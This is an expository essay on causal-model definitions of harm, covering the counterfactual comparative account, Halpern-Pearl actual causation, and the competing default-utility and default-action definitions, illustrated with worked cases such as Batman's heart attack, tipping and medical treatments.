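# Default and normality conditions in causal definitions of harm

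## Causal models and the counterfactual account of harm

A definition of harm states when an event or action harms someone, rather than leaving them unaffected or merely failing to help them. Doctors swear to do no harm, courts look for significant harm before they find negligence, and John Stuart Mill held that people should be free to act as they like so long as they do not harm others. Despite the concept's importance, philosophers have had trouble defining it. Ben Bradley reviewed the attempts in 2012, called the results "a mess" and proposed that moral philosophers replace the concept with less problematic ones.

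More recent work defines harm using causal models, which represent cause and effect mathematically. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2024) take this approach partly because software that picks drug doses or steers cars cannot rely on an informal understanding of harm. Both definitions compare what actually happened with a standard, called a default. They include a default because there are problems with the simpler idea that harming people means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

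### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that relate them. The values of background variables come from outside the model, and the equations determine the value of each remaining variable from the variables it depends on.

Take a model of a doctor and a patient with two variables of interest. T is 1 if the doctor gives a drug and 0 if not; R is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. Behind them stand two background variables. One, U, covers whatever leads the doctor to prescribe. The other, V, is 1 if the patient's body would clear the infection unaided. The equations are:

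- T = U
- R = 1 if T = 1 or V = 1; otherwise R = 0

A context assigns a value to every background variable. As long as no variable affects its own causes, the context determines the value of every other variable in the model. For example, if U = 1 and V = 0, the doctor treats and the patient recovers.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. Setting T to 0 in the context just described gives R = 0, so this patient would not have recovered without the drug. A claim like this, about what would have happened in the same context under an intervention, is called a counterfactual. In the context U = 1 and V = 1, the doctor again treats and the patient again recovers, but setting T to 0 leaves R at 1. The two patients have identical medical records, but only the first needed the drug. If half of all patients would clear the infection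 unaided, independently of whether the doctor treats them, a treated patient who recovered has a 50% chance of having needed the drug. This figure comes from the equations, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment.

The equations also run in only one direction. Halpern (2015) points out in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that writing X = U + Y does not justify the reverse equation Y = X − U. For example, curing the patient by some other means would not change the doctor's prescription.

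### Worse off than otherwise

The counterfactual comparative account holds that an event harms someone exactly when they would have been better off without it. For example, if a bus hits Robin, the collision harms him because he would have been better off had it missed. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh still describes such accounts as dominant, but raises a new objection to them.

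The account is appealing partly because it presupposes little. It compares two levels of well-being without specifying what well-being is, so hedonists and desire-satisfaction theorists can both use it. It also concerns overall harm, so an operation that wounds a patient does not count as harming her if she ends up healthier than she would have been without it.

Philosophers usually work out what would have happened without an event by considering the possible world most like ours in which it does not occur, but sometimes several worlds are equally similar. In *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, Pitcovski and Peet (2022) imagine Ruth, who plans to toss a coin at the next junction but dies before she gets there. Heads would have led her to treasure and a stretch of life worth 5, and tails to kidnappers and one worth −5, so whether death harmed her depends on a toss that never took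 place. In a structural causal model, the modeller has to include a background variable that determines how the coin would land. Each context then yields one answer, and the uncertainty is about which context is actual.

Beckers and colleagues translate the account into this framework. Let X be the event, O the outcome for the person and u(O) its utility, a number for how good the outcome is. Then X = x counterfactually harms the person if there is an alternative x′ such that:

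- C1: X = x and O = o are what actually happened
- C2: had X been x′, the outcome would have been o′
- C3: u(o) is lower than u(o′)

### The heart attack and the cannonball

In Bradley's best-known counterexample, which Hanna (2015) quotes and tries to answer in *Harm*, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. If life has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, Batman gets 0 with or without the heart attack. C3 therefore fails, and the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which most people find hard to accept.

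Beckers and colleagues' paper describes a grimmer counterpart to this case. A military drone bombs a camp that turns out to hold refugees, whom a rebel group was about to attack and kill. On the counterfactual account, the bombing harmed none of the refugees.

In this pattern, which philosophers call preemption, one process produces an outcome and thereby prevents another from producing it. Preemption was already a problem for theories of causation. The but-for test, familiar from law, counts X as a cause of Y if Y would not have happened without X. Halpern illustrates its failure with Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers, so the but-for test does not count her throw as a cause, although it plainly was one.

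In 2001, Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed to remedy this by applying the but-for test under a contingency, that is, with some other variables held fixed. If Billy does not throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on Suzy. But if Suzy does not throw, it depends on Billy, so the test makes him a cause too unless the definition restricts which contingencies are allowed. Their original definition allowed too many. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under that definition, A's loading of the unfired gun counts as a cause of the death, because the death depends on it in the contingency where B shoots and C does not.

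Halpern's 2015 version, known as the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, permits only contingencies that hold variables at the values they actually took. B did not in fact fire, so nobody may suppose that he did. Beckers and colleagues use a contrastive form of it, which compares the event with a specific alternative. It defines actual causation, the relation between one particular event and another that it brought about. X = x rather than x′ is an actual cause of O = o rather than o′, in a given model and context, if three conditions hold:

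- AC1: X = x and O = o both actually happened.
- AC2: there is a set W of variables, possibly empty, such that with every variable in W held at its actual value, changing X from x to x′ changes the outcome from o to o′.
- AC3: X contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 excludes causes with unnecessary parts, so dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing cannot together count as the cause of a forest fire.

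Applying this to Batman takes a model that records how he died. Let H be the heart attack, C the cannonball's strike and D his death. Add S for "his heart attack kills him" and K for "the cannonball kills him". The equations are:

- S = H
- K = 1 if C = 1 and S = 0; otherwise K = 0
- D = 1 if S = 1 or K = 1; otherwise D = 0

The equation for K expresses the fact that a cannonball cannot kill a man who is already dead. In the actual context H = 1 and C = 1. Four calculations settle the matter:

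| Situation | H | C | S | K | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No heart attack | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No heart attack, K held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No cannonball | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the heart attack alone doesn't change the outcome, so the but-for test fails. But if K is held at 0, its actual value, removing the heart attack lets Batman live. AC2 therefore holds with W containing just K, and the heart attack rather than its absence caused him to die rather than live. Removing the cannonball, however, doesn't save Batman whichever variables are held at their actual values, because S is still 1.

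Holding K at 0 describes a strange case in which a cannonball strikes a living man without killing him. This is justified because the cannonball did not in fact kill Batman. The result also depends on including S and K in the model. Without them, the only equation left is that Batman dies if H = 1 or C = 1, which treats the heart attack and the cannonball alike. The modified definition then makes them a cause only jointly, which seems right when two bullets kill a person at the same instant but wrong for Batman. Beckers and colleagues accept that such modelling choices are open to dispute and claim only that a causal model makes the dispute explicit. Halpern is similarly modest about the definition, saying that he knows of no way to prove one correct, only ways to show that it is useful.

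Hanna accepts the counterfactual account's verdict. On this view, a heart attack that spares Batman an equally painful death a moment later is harmful in one respect, because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive him of his future, but it is not harmful overall. Bradley concedes that a man who knew he was about to die either way would have little reason to care which way, but replies with another case. Bobby Knight, enraged at a philosopher named Phil, chokes him, but would have dismembered him if he hadn't applied what he learned in anger management. On the counterfactual account, the choking benefits Phil. To avoid this result, Hanna revises the account for free acts and compares the choking with Knight not trying to hurt Phil at all. This is a substantial concession, because Hanna has chosen the baseline on grounds other than what would have happened.

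Conditions C1 to C3 give the same verdict on Knight more easily, because they allow any alternative x′ in the model, including leaving Phil alone. But they also imply that an agent harms someone whenever the model contains a better option for that person.

### Golf clubs

Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Otherwise he would have given them to Robin, who would have been better off. Let G be 1 if Batman gives the clubs and O be 1 if Robin has them, with the single equation O = G. Let Robin's utility be 0.5 without the clubs and 0.6 with them. C1 to C3 all hold, and together they imply that Batman harmed Robin. Bradley finds this implausible, on the ground that merely failing to benefit someone is not harming them.

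Replacing the but-for test with the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of actual causation does not remove the verdict that Batman harms Robin. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is also an actual cause, and Batman's decision is a but-for cause of Robin having no clubs. The replacement can therefore only add harms, as it did with the heart attack.

Defenders of the counterfactual account have tried to avoid counting failures to benefit as harms by requiring that a harm be an event. Hanna argues that if Batman simply never gives Robin the $100 in his pocket, nothing has happened that could be a harm. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, replies that this rewards indifference, because a Batman who never thinks of Robin does no harm, while a kinder one who considers the gift and decides against it does. Excluding omissions altogether would also be unwise. Someone who promises to water a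 neighbour's plants but doesn't looks like a cause of the plants' death, and structural causal models treat not watering as a value of a variable like any other.

Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, relies on the sensitivity of counterfactuals to context, in the everyday sense of the word. In his example, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. Archie's generous intention was probably shaky, so even if he had not changed his mind just then, Jughead might well not have received the hat. Hanna objects that this depends on Archie's reasons for changing his mind. If a snobbish critic talked him out of a firm plan, the nearest alternative may well be one in which Jughead gets the hat.

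Hanna accepts the verdict that Batman harms Robin by deciding to keep the golf clubs. In Bradley's original version, the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Hanna thinks the Joker harms Robin a little, and since he does so only by changing Batman's mind, Batman's change of mind must harm Robin too. For readers who think even the Joker doesn't harm Robin, Hanna suggests counting only losses above a certain size. A threshold would remove trivial cases, but it would not separate harm from failure to benefit, because a withheld gift can be a larger loss than a real harm.

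### Same equations, different verdicts

Beckers and colleagues compare the golf clubs case with one in which Batman considers tipping his waiter but decides to keep the money. In the United States, where a waiter's income depends substantially on tips, many people would say that Batman harmed the waiter. Yet the model is the same as in Robin's case. Batman makes a yes-or-no choice, the outcome depends on it, and the other person is better off if he gives. The utilities can be the same too, 0.5 if he doesn't give and 0.6 if he does.

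This pair is meant to show that causal structure and utility are not enough to define harm. The two cases have the same equations, context and utilities, but the right answers differ. A definition that takes only these inputs must give the same answer in both cases, so it will get one of them wrong, however refined its notion of causation.

One could object that the models are not the same. Extra variables separated Suzy from Billy, and perhaps a variable for what the waiter was counting on would separate him from Robin. This works if the waiter suffers some further loss, such as being unable to pay the rent, but then the utilities differ and the example has changed. If the new variable records only that the waiter expected or deserved a tip, without affecting how well off he ends up, it makes no difference to C1 to C3, and a definition would need a further rule to take it into account.

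The other way to resist the argument from identical structure is to deny that the verdicts differ. Hanna attributes much of the intuition about golf clubs to a tendency to call acts harmful when we think they are wrong. On that view, Batman harms both Robin and the waiter, and the cases differ only in how much he owes each of them. The argument therefore applies only to those who want "harm" to mark the difference between the two cases, as Beckers and colleagues do, even though they too regard harm as morally neutral.

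Theories of causation face the same difficulty even when they don't mention harm. Two soldiers await an officer's order to shoot. One will obey, and the other, a spy, will shoot only if the officer gives no order, so the victim will die either way. It sounds natural to say that the officer caused the death if he gives the order, but much less natural if he stays silent, although the causal structure is the same. A common response is to add a normative element to the analysis of causation.

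Researchers have proposed adding a default to causal definitions of harm, and it can enter in three places. Beckers and colleagues apply it to the outcome, which must fall below a default level of utility to count as harm. Richens and colleagues apply it to the action, and compare results against those of a default action or policy. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, writing about causation, rank whole situations by how normal they are and use the ranking to limit which contingencies count.

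## Harm as an outcome below a default utility

Beckers and colleagues start with a causal utility model, which adds three things to a structural causal model. A variable O represents the complete outcome for the person in question. A function u gives each possible outcome a utility from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A number d on the same scale is the default utility.

O covers everything in the outcome that matters to her. If an accident costs her both a leg and a job, that is one outcome with one utility, and the model leaves out any effect of the first loss on the second. The utilities are usually her own, but the parent's utilities may be more suitable than the child's for judging, for example, whether a parent harms a child by refusing ice cream. The default can vary with the context, although Beckers and colleagues use a single number in each of their examples.

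### The three conditions

Suppose that X = x and O = o are what actually happened. Then X = x harms the person if there is an alternative x′ such that:

- H1: u(o) is lower than d
- H2: for some outcome o′ with a higher utility than o, X = x rather than x′ is an actual cause of O = o rather than o′

The event strictly harms the person if the same x′ also meets a third condition:

- H3: u(o) is no higher than u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would have followed had X been x′, with no other variables held fixed

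H1 is new, while H2 makes precise a 2016 proposal by the philosopher Bontly. He proposed that an event harms someone if it, rather than a contrasting event, puts her in a worse state rather than a better one. H2 differs from conditions C1 to C3 of the counterfactual account by using actual causation instead of the but-for test.

Together, H1 and H2 handle both of Bradley's problem cases. For Batman's heart attack, the natural default is the utility of being alive, which is 1. Batman ends up with utility 0, so H1 holds. H2 holds because the heart attack was an actual cause of his death. Since both conditions hold, the heart attack harmed him.

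Robin's utility is 0.5 without the golf clubs and 0.6 with them. Beckers and colleagues set d at 0.5 because nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect the clubs. He ends up at the default rather than below it, so H1 fails. An American waiter can expect a tip, so d is 0.6, and a waiter who gets no tip falls below it and is harmed. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, d is 0.5 and a waiter who gets none is not harmed. For Robin, too, d would plausibly be 0.6 if Batman were a professional golfer, Robin had been his caddy for years, and Batman had bought him clubs at the start of every season.

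The default thus distinguishes cases that have identical equations and utilities, but only because the modeller supplies the distinguishing information. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing d. They regard this flexibility as a strength, because people who disagree about whether something such as euthanasia is harmful can trace their disagreement to different defaults.

### Harm and strict harm

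H3 deals with events that cause something bad while preventing something worse. In the original cannonball case, both deaths have a utility of 0. Suppose instead that the heart attack is painless and the cannonball agonising, so that death by heart attack has a utility of 0.1 and death by cannonball a utility of 0. H1 and H2 still hold, because Batman's utility is 0.1 and, with K (the variable for death by cannonball) held at 0, he would have lived without the heart attack. But if nothing is held fixed, removing the heart attack leads to death by cannonball and a utility of 0. H3 therefore fails, so the heart attack harmed Batman but did not strictly harm him.

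Beckers and colleagues expect such cases to be rare. They require at least three possible outcomes, and actual causation must differ from but-for causation. The real alternative must also be worse than what happened, and what happened must be worse than the contrasting outcome o′.

They also point out that whenever an event harms someone without strictly harming them, the alternative would have strictly harmed them. In the revised story, *not* having a heart attack would have strictly harmed Batman. This is an odd way to describe good health, but the point is more useful for choices. A manufacturer whose self-driving car hits a fence to avoid a worse crash can admit that the car harmed its driver and still defend the car's action.

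### When the default is out of reach

A simpler definition would drop the comparison with o′ and count an event as harmful whenever it causes an outcome below d. Beckers and colleagues reject this because the default is sometimes unattainable. For some diseases, surgery offers only a temporary cure. If it succeeds, the patient gets some relief, and if it fails, she dies. Her default, like anyone's, is to be alive and healthy. On the simpler definition, a successful operation would harm her even though it had the best possible result. H2 avoids this by requiring a better outcome for comparison.

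The simpler definition can also go wrong when the default is attainable. In a case that Beckers and colleagues take from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, Barney has a painful disease. Taking pill A on Monday and pill B on Tuesday would cure him completely, taking only pill A would cure him partially, and nothing helps without pill A. Barney wrongly believes that pill A alone will cure him completely, so he takes it and skips pill B. The complete cure has a utility of 1, the partial cure 0.5 and no cure 0, and the default utility d is 1.

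Taking pill A on Monday caused Barney's outcome of 0.5, which is below the default, so the simpler definition counts it as harm. But he would have ended up at 0 without it, so H2 fails for pill A, which seems right. The harm came from his decision on Tuesday to skip pill B. H2 holds for that decision because taking B as well would have brought him up to 1.

H2 can hold even when no better outcome was available, because actual causation allows the modeller to hold variables fixed. Beckers and colleagues describe a forced choice between two children, only one of whom can live. Suppose the chooser's utility is 0.4 if either child lives alone and 1 if both live, the default d is 1, and the chooser saves the first child. If we hold that child's survival fixed and switch the choice to the second, both live, so H1 and H2 hold. H3 also holds, because actually choosing the second child would have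 given the same utility of 0.4. The choice therefore strictly harms the chooser, although it does no harm on the counterfactual account.

Beckers and colleagues accept this result. But nobody could have saved both children, just as nobody could have permanently cured the surgical patient. If the lack of a better option is a reason not to call the operation harmful, it seems to be a reason not to call the choice harmful either.

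The verdict also depends on which alternatives the modeller includes. In an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and accidentally breaks her arm. If the only alternative in the model is leaving Betty to drown, the rescue does not harm her. Suppose the model also includes a rescue without injury, and the utilities are 0 for drowning, 0.9 for rescue with a broken arm and 1 for rescue unhurt. Veronica then harms Betty if d is 1. Beckers and colleagues also consider setting d at the utility of drowning, which means Veronica does not harm Betty. They find this verdict defensible because survival is presumably all that matters to Betty at the time.

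That default is lower than it needs to be. With d at 0, no outcome can fall below the default, so Veronica would not harm Betty even by holding her head under water. With d at 0.9, the rescue would not count as harm, but drowning still could.

### Amounts of harm

So far the definition only determines whether an event harms someone. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm*, extend it to measure how much. If X = x rather than x′ caused O = o rather than o′, the harm relative to that alternative and outcome is:

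max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

The harm done by X = x is the largest value of this expression over every x′ and o′ for which the causal claim holds, or 0 if there are none. Because of the inner minimum, the loss is measured from the actual outcome up to either the default d or the contrasting outcome, whichever is worse. The harm is positive exactly when H1 and H2 both hold. H3 does not affect it, although a strict variant of the definition sets the harm to 0 where H3 fails.

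Deciding whether harm occurred is at least as hard as deciding actual causation, which is among the hardest problems in the complexity class DP. Nobody therefore has an efficient method for large models, but Beckers and colleagues expect that many practical models will be small enough to check every possibility.

Their example of a restaurant tip shows how the formula works. Alice's bill is $100, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. A 20% tip is customary, so d is 0.2. The restaurant accepts only cash tips and there is no cash machine nearby, so Alice can tip at most what she has in her wallet. The table compares the cases where she has $5 and where she has $30.

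| Tip | Waiter's utility | Harm if she has $5 | Harm if she has $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| $5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |
| $20 | 0.20 | not possible | 0 |
| $30 | 0.30 | not possible | 0 |

If she has $5 in her wallet, the best alternative to a $1 tip is a $5 tip, so the $1 tip does a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. Tipping all $5 does no harm, even though the waiter ends up far below the default. If she has $30, the best alternative is above the default, so the formula measures harm from the default of 0.2, and a $5 tip does a harm of 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15.

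Because harm is measured against a default, minimising harm differs from maximising utility. If Alice has $30 to spend and the default tip is $20, she maximises the waiter's utility by giving him all $30, but she needs to tip only $20 to avoid harming him.

Harm also depends on where the model begins. If the model included Alice's earlier decision to go out with only $5 instead of the $30 she could have brought, that decision would harm the waiter by 0.15 when she leaves him the $5.

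With a single default, a $19.99 tip does a small harm and a $20 tip does none. The longer version of the paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), allows a default interval instead. Outcomes below the interval can count as harm, outcomes above it can count as benefit, and outcomes inside it are neither. If custom allowed any tip from 15% to 20% and Alice had $30, a $10 tip would harm the waiter by 0.05, a $25 tip would benefit him, and an $18 tip would do neither.

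### Medication or surgery

In most decisions, nobody knows which context is actual. The simplest approach is to use expected harm, which multiplies the harm in each context by the probability of that context and adds up the results. Beckers and colleagues don't think this approach is always appropriate. For example, people react differently to a policy that is certain to harm one particular person and a policy that spreads the same expected harm over a population. But Beckers and colleagues do use expected harm to compare two treatments for a single patient.

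Medication would keep the patient stable without curing him, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery would either cure him, with a utility of 1, or, with probability p, kill him, with a utility of 0. The expected utility is 0.5 for medication and 1 − p for surgery, so surgery is better if p is below 0.5.

Suppose first that the patient regards anything short of full health as unacceptable, so the default utility d is 1. The paper gives an expected harm of 0.5 for medication and p for surgery, which are the average distances from the outcome to the default. The definition itself gives different figures because it also depends on what the alternative would have achieved.

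There are two contexts to consider, one in which the patient would survive surgery and one in which he would not:

- If he would survive, medication does a harm of min(1, 1) − 0.5 = 0.5, since surgery would have cured him. Surgery does no harm.
- If he would die, medication does no harm, since surgery would have been worse. Surgery does a harm of min(1, 0.5) − 0 = 0.5, since medication would have kept him at 0.5.

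The first context has a probability of 1 − p and the second a probability of p. The expected harm is therefore 0.5(1 − p) for medication and 0.5p for surgery. If p is 0.1, these are 0.45 and 0.05, compared with the paper's figures of 0.5 and 0.1. On both sets of figures, surgery does less harm than medication when p is below 0.5, so the choice is the same.

Now suppose the patient has been on medication long enough to get used to it. Beckers and colleagues consider 0.5 a reasonable default for him. Medication then does no harm, because he is never below the default. Surgery does an expected harm of 0.5p, as the paper also finds. To minimise harm, the doctor should choose medication however small the chance p of death is, even though surgery would otherwise be certain to cure the patient.

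Under the definition, the harm of surgery is 0.5p with either default, because the only alternative never does better than 0.5. Changing the default reverses the choice because it lowers the harm of medication from 0.5(1 − p) to 0. In the paper's figures, by contrast, the harm of surgery appears to halve, from p to 0.5p.

For defaults between 0.5 and 1, the harm of medication is (d − 0.5)(1 − p), so surgery does less harm when p is below (2d − 1)/(2d). The doctor should operate if the risk of death is below a third when d is 0.75, or below a sixth when d is 0.6. The patient's prospects and preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference in acceptable risk comes only from the default. Beckers and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a suitable default can express a reluctance to gamble with what the patient already has.

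The calculation also depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose that d is 1 and we add a variable for whether the patient has a fatal reaction during surgery. If he takes the medication, no such reaction occurs. If we hold that fact fixed and switch to surgery, he is completely cured, even in the context where surgery would really have killed him. Medication now causes a harm of 0.5 in both contexts, while the expected harm of surgery is still 0.5p. A doctor minimising expected harm would then operate even if p were 0.9. Because of H3, medication harms the patient but does not strictly harm him in the context where surgery would kill him, so the strict variant restores the figure of 0.5(1 − p) for medication.

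Richens and colleagues object more generally to taking the largest harm over all alternatives. With d at 1, a drug that keeps a patient stable counts as harmful if another treatment would have worked better. They argue that people normally compare medicines with a placebo or no treatment, and would call such a drug less effective, not harmful. Beckers and colleagues accept this consequence, and calculate that a treatment that never harms anyone under the rival definition harms 16% of patients under their own. Lowering d can remove this kind of harm, but d would have to reflect what the patient could expect without treatment, which already compares the drug with a particular course of action.

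### A theft that someone else makes good

Richens and colleagues also object to the threshold itself. In one of their examples, Bob has $1. Alice hacks into his credit card and steals $K. His colleague Eve sees this, takes pity on him and gives him $K. Let K be 100, and measure Bob's utility in dollars.

Bob ends up with the $1 he started with. If d is 1, as seems natural, H1 fails and Alice did not harm him. H2 holds because the theft is an actual cause of Bob's having $1 rather than $101. If we hold Eve's gift fixed and remove the theft, he has $101. For any default of at least 1, the formula gives a harm of min(d, 101) − 1, so d must be at least 101 for the harm to be 100. But it is hard to see why Bob should expect to have $101, and if Alice had stolen more, the default would have to be higher still. Richens and colleagues think the default should not depend on how much she decided to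 steal.

Beckers and colleagues accept that the theft did not harm Bob, who is reimbursed and unaware of it. They reply that calling stealing harmful regardless treats harm as a moral notion, close to blame, whereas they intend it to be morally neutral. The theft is also harmless on the counterfactual account, because without it Eve would have given Bob nothing and he would still have had $1. Richens and colleagues get the opposite result only by leaving Eve's reaction out of the comparison.

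The appeal to moral neutrality doesn't settle the matter. If the wind had blown away $100 of Bob's money and Eve had replaced it, nobody would be to blame, but it would still be natural to say that Bob suffered a loss and Eve made up for it. A better reply within the same framework is to let O represent Bob's position just before Eve's gift, when he was $99 in debt. With d at 1, H1 holds and the harm is 1 − (−99) = 100. Alice then harmed Bob for a while, but he was no worse off by the end of the day. The modeller therefore has to decide when to measure the outcome as well as what to compare it with.

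The threshold causes a similar problem when a victim remains well off. Richens and colleagues point out that stealing half of a lottery winner's jackpot arguably harms the winner, although having half a jackpot is not a bad state to be in. Any default set at an ordinary standard of living would imply no harm. Since d can vary with the context, a modeller can raise it to the utility of the whole jackpot, but it then represents what the winner had, or had a right to keep, rather than a level below which life is going badly.

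### The golf clubs and the robber

Another of their examples adds a robber to the story of the golf clubs. Batman, who has no obligation to give Robin the clubs, decides to keep them. Unknown to Batman, a robber is planning to attack Robin, but would not dare to if Robin were holding a golf club. Robin has no club, and the robber robs him.

Let Robin's utility be 0.2 if he is robbed, 0.5 if he is left alone without clubs and 0.6 if he has them. The default of 0.5 from the original story still seems right. The robber harms Robin by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. For Batman, the contrasting outcome is 0.6, so his decision also harms Robin by min(0.5, 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.3. Without the robber, the same decision did no harm.

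A different default would not help, because d must be above 0.2 for the robbery to count as harm, and any such default makes Batman's decision harmful too. H3 doesn't exclude Batman's decision either, because Robin would have been better off with the clubs. Richens and colleagues conclude that the definition wrongly counts a failure to benefit as harm, which the default was supposed to prevent.

Beckers and colleagues reply that this case differs from the original, in which Batman caused Robin to be without golf clubs. Here, Batman caused Robin to be robbed. The default is the same in both cases, but Robin ends up below it only when he is robbed. They add that calling the decision harmful does not make Batman blameworthy.

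The reply is consistent, but the threshold keeps a failure to benefit from counting as harm only if the person ends up at or above d. If she ends up below d, anyone who could have made her better off has harmed her, even if they didn't know of the danger or owe her any help. In Robin's case, the formula assigns Batman and the robber the same amount of harm, 0.3. Anyone who wants to treat them differently needs a separate account of blame or responsibility.

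Beckers and colleagues trace the disagreement to each side's choice of default. Richens and colleagues say that Batman does no harm in the original case because he has no obligation to give Robin the clubs, which makes keeping them the default action. His obligations are the same when a robber is waiting, so on their definition he does no harm in that case either.

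## Harm as doing worse than a default action

Richens and colleagues also use a default, but theirs is an action or policy, written ā, rather than a level of well-being. On their definition, an action harms someone to the extent that she would have been better off if the agent had taken ā instead. This is a version of the counterfactual comparative account in which the evaluator chooses the alternative instead of asking what would have happened if the agent had not acted.

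Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is therefore 80% with either treatment. They say doctors nevertheless favour treatment 1, because treatment 2 kills some people who would have lived without it.

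Their model of the example has three independent background variables:

- Half of patients are robust, meaning that they recover without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1.
- 20% have a fatal allergy to treatment 2.

Untreated patients survive if they are robust. Patients on treatment 1 survive if they are robust or not resistant, and patients on treatment 2 survive if they are not allergic. Survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0.

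### Expected shortfall

Suppose the agent took action a and the outcome was y. The harm compared with ā is:

h(a, y) = E[max(0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y))]

Here y\* is the outcome that would have followed from ā, and E is an average over the contexts compatible with a and y, weighted by their probability. To calculate it, an evaluator replaces a with ā in each of these contexts and averages the losses. The loss is 0 in any context where ā would have been no better, so contexts where a did better than ā don't offset those where it did worse.

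If the default is to give no treatment, the harm to a patient who dies after treatment 2 is 0.5. She must have been allergic, but being allergic doesn't make her more or less likely to have been robust, so there is a 50% chance that she would have survived untreated. The harm to a patient who dies after treatment 1 is 0, because she cannot have been robust and so would have died untreated as well.

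Before anyone takes a treatment, its expected harm is the average harm over its possible outcomes. This is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for treatment 2 and 0 for treatment 1. The treatments have equal survival rates but differ in which patients die.

### Changing the default

The definition works with any default. If the default is treatment 1, giving no treatment harms the patients who are neither robust nor resistant, since treatment 1 would have saved them. They make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of all patients. Treatment 2 harms the allergic patients who would have survived with treatment 1, who make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of all patients.

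If the default is treatment 2, withholding treatment harms the patients who are neither robust nor allergic, a proportion of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Treatment 1 harms the 20% who die on it, except those whom treatment 2 would also have killed, which leaves 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

The last row of the table shows the expected harm under the default-utility definition of Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, with d equal to the utility of survival.

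| Comparison | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default action: no treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Default action: treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Default action: treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Default utility: survival | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The 0.16 and 0.20 in the last row come from *Quantifying Harm*. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die on it but would have survived on treatment 2, which gives 0.16. Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway, because it preempts the disease as Batman's heart attack preempts the cannonball. This gives 0.20. The same method gives 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46 for no treatment, because half of untreated patients die, and all but the 8% of them who are both resistant and allergic would have survived on at least one of the treatments.

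Both definitions rank treatment 1 as less harmful than treatment 2, but for different reasons. With no treatment as the default action, treatment 2 is worse because it kills robust patients. With a default utility, the difference between 0.16 and 0.20 comes from the 4% of patients who are allergic, resistant and not robust. Treatment 2 kills them, but they would have died whatever the doctor did. If the default-utility definition used the but-for test, both treatments would score 0.16.

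The figure for treatment 1 assumes that treatment 2 does nothing against the disease in allergic patients. If treatment 2 would cure them were it not for the allergic reaction, we can hold the absence of a reaction fixed, as in the example of medication and surgery. Treatment 1 then harms all 20% who die on it, so the two treatments are equally harmful.

### The default as part of the question

Richens and colleagues think the right row of the table depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In their framework, a question about harm includes a causal model, a utility function and a default. They think that asking whether an action was harmful without specifying a default is like asking whether a drug is effective without specifying what the control arm of the trial receives. The question is incomplete, although the context often makes the comparison obvious. They offer no general method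 for choosing the default.

For example, suppose an untreated patient dies. If guidelines required her doctor to give treatment 1, that is the natural default. The patient was not robust, but there is a 60% chance she was not resistant either, so the harm is 0.6. If it was instead a passing bystander with no duty of care who failed to treat her, the natural default is no treatment and the harm is 0. Richens and colleagues add that the bystander's inaction may still be morally wrong.

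The comparison with trials is helpful but limited. Researchers normally choose the control treatment before they see any results, whereas people usually ask about harm after something has gone wrong, when they already know which comparison would favour them.

### The guideline drug

Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than her original illness. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed her. But if the doctor was following clinical guidelines, the most obvious default is to prescribe the drug. The definition then compares prescribing the drug with itself, so the harm is 0 in every context. They object that this makes the default action harmless by construction, even when it goes badly wrong.

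Richens and colleagues call this a misconception. Their definition implies only that an action is harmless compared with itself, just as a trial would find no effect if both arms received the same drug. The default is a baseline and need not be the morally preferable action. In the allergy case, they ask what the drug did to the patient, regardless of what the doctor was supposed to do, so they compare it with no treatment. With that baseline, if guidelines recommend treatment 2 and a patient dies of an allergic reaction to it, the harm is 0.5 rather than 0.

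They consider the rival definition's threshold a more serious problem because it can rule out harm compared with any alternative, whereas their own definition rules out harm only when the alternative is the same action.

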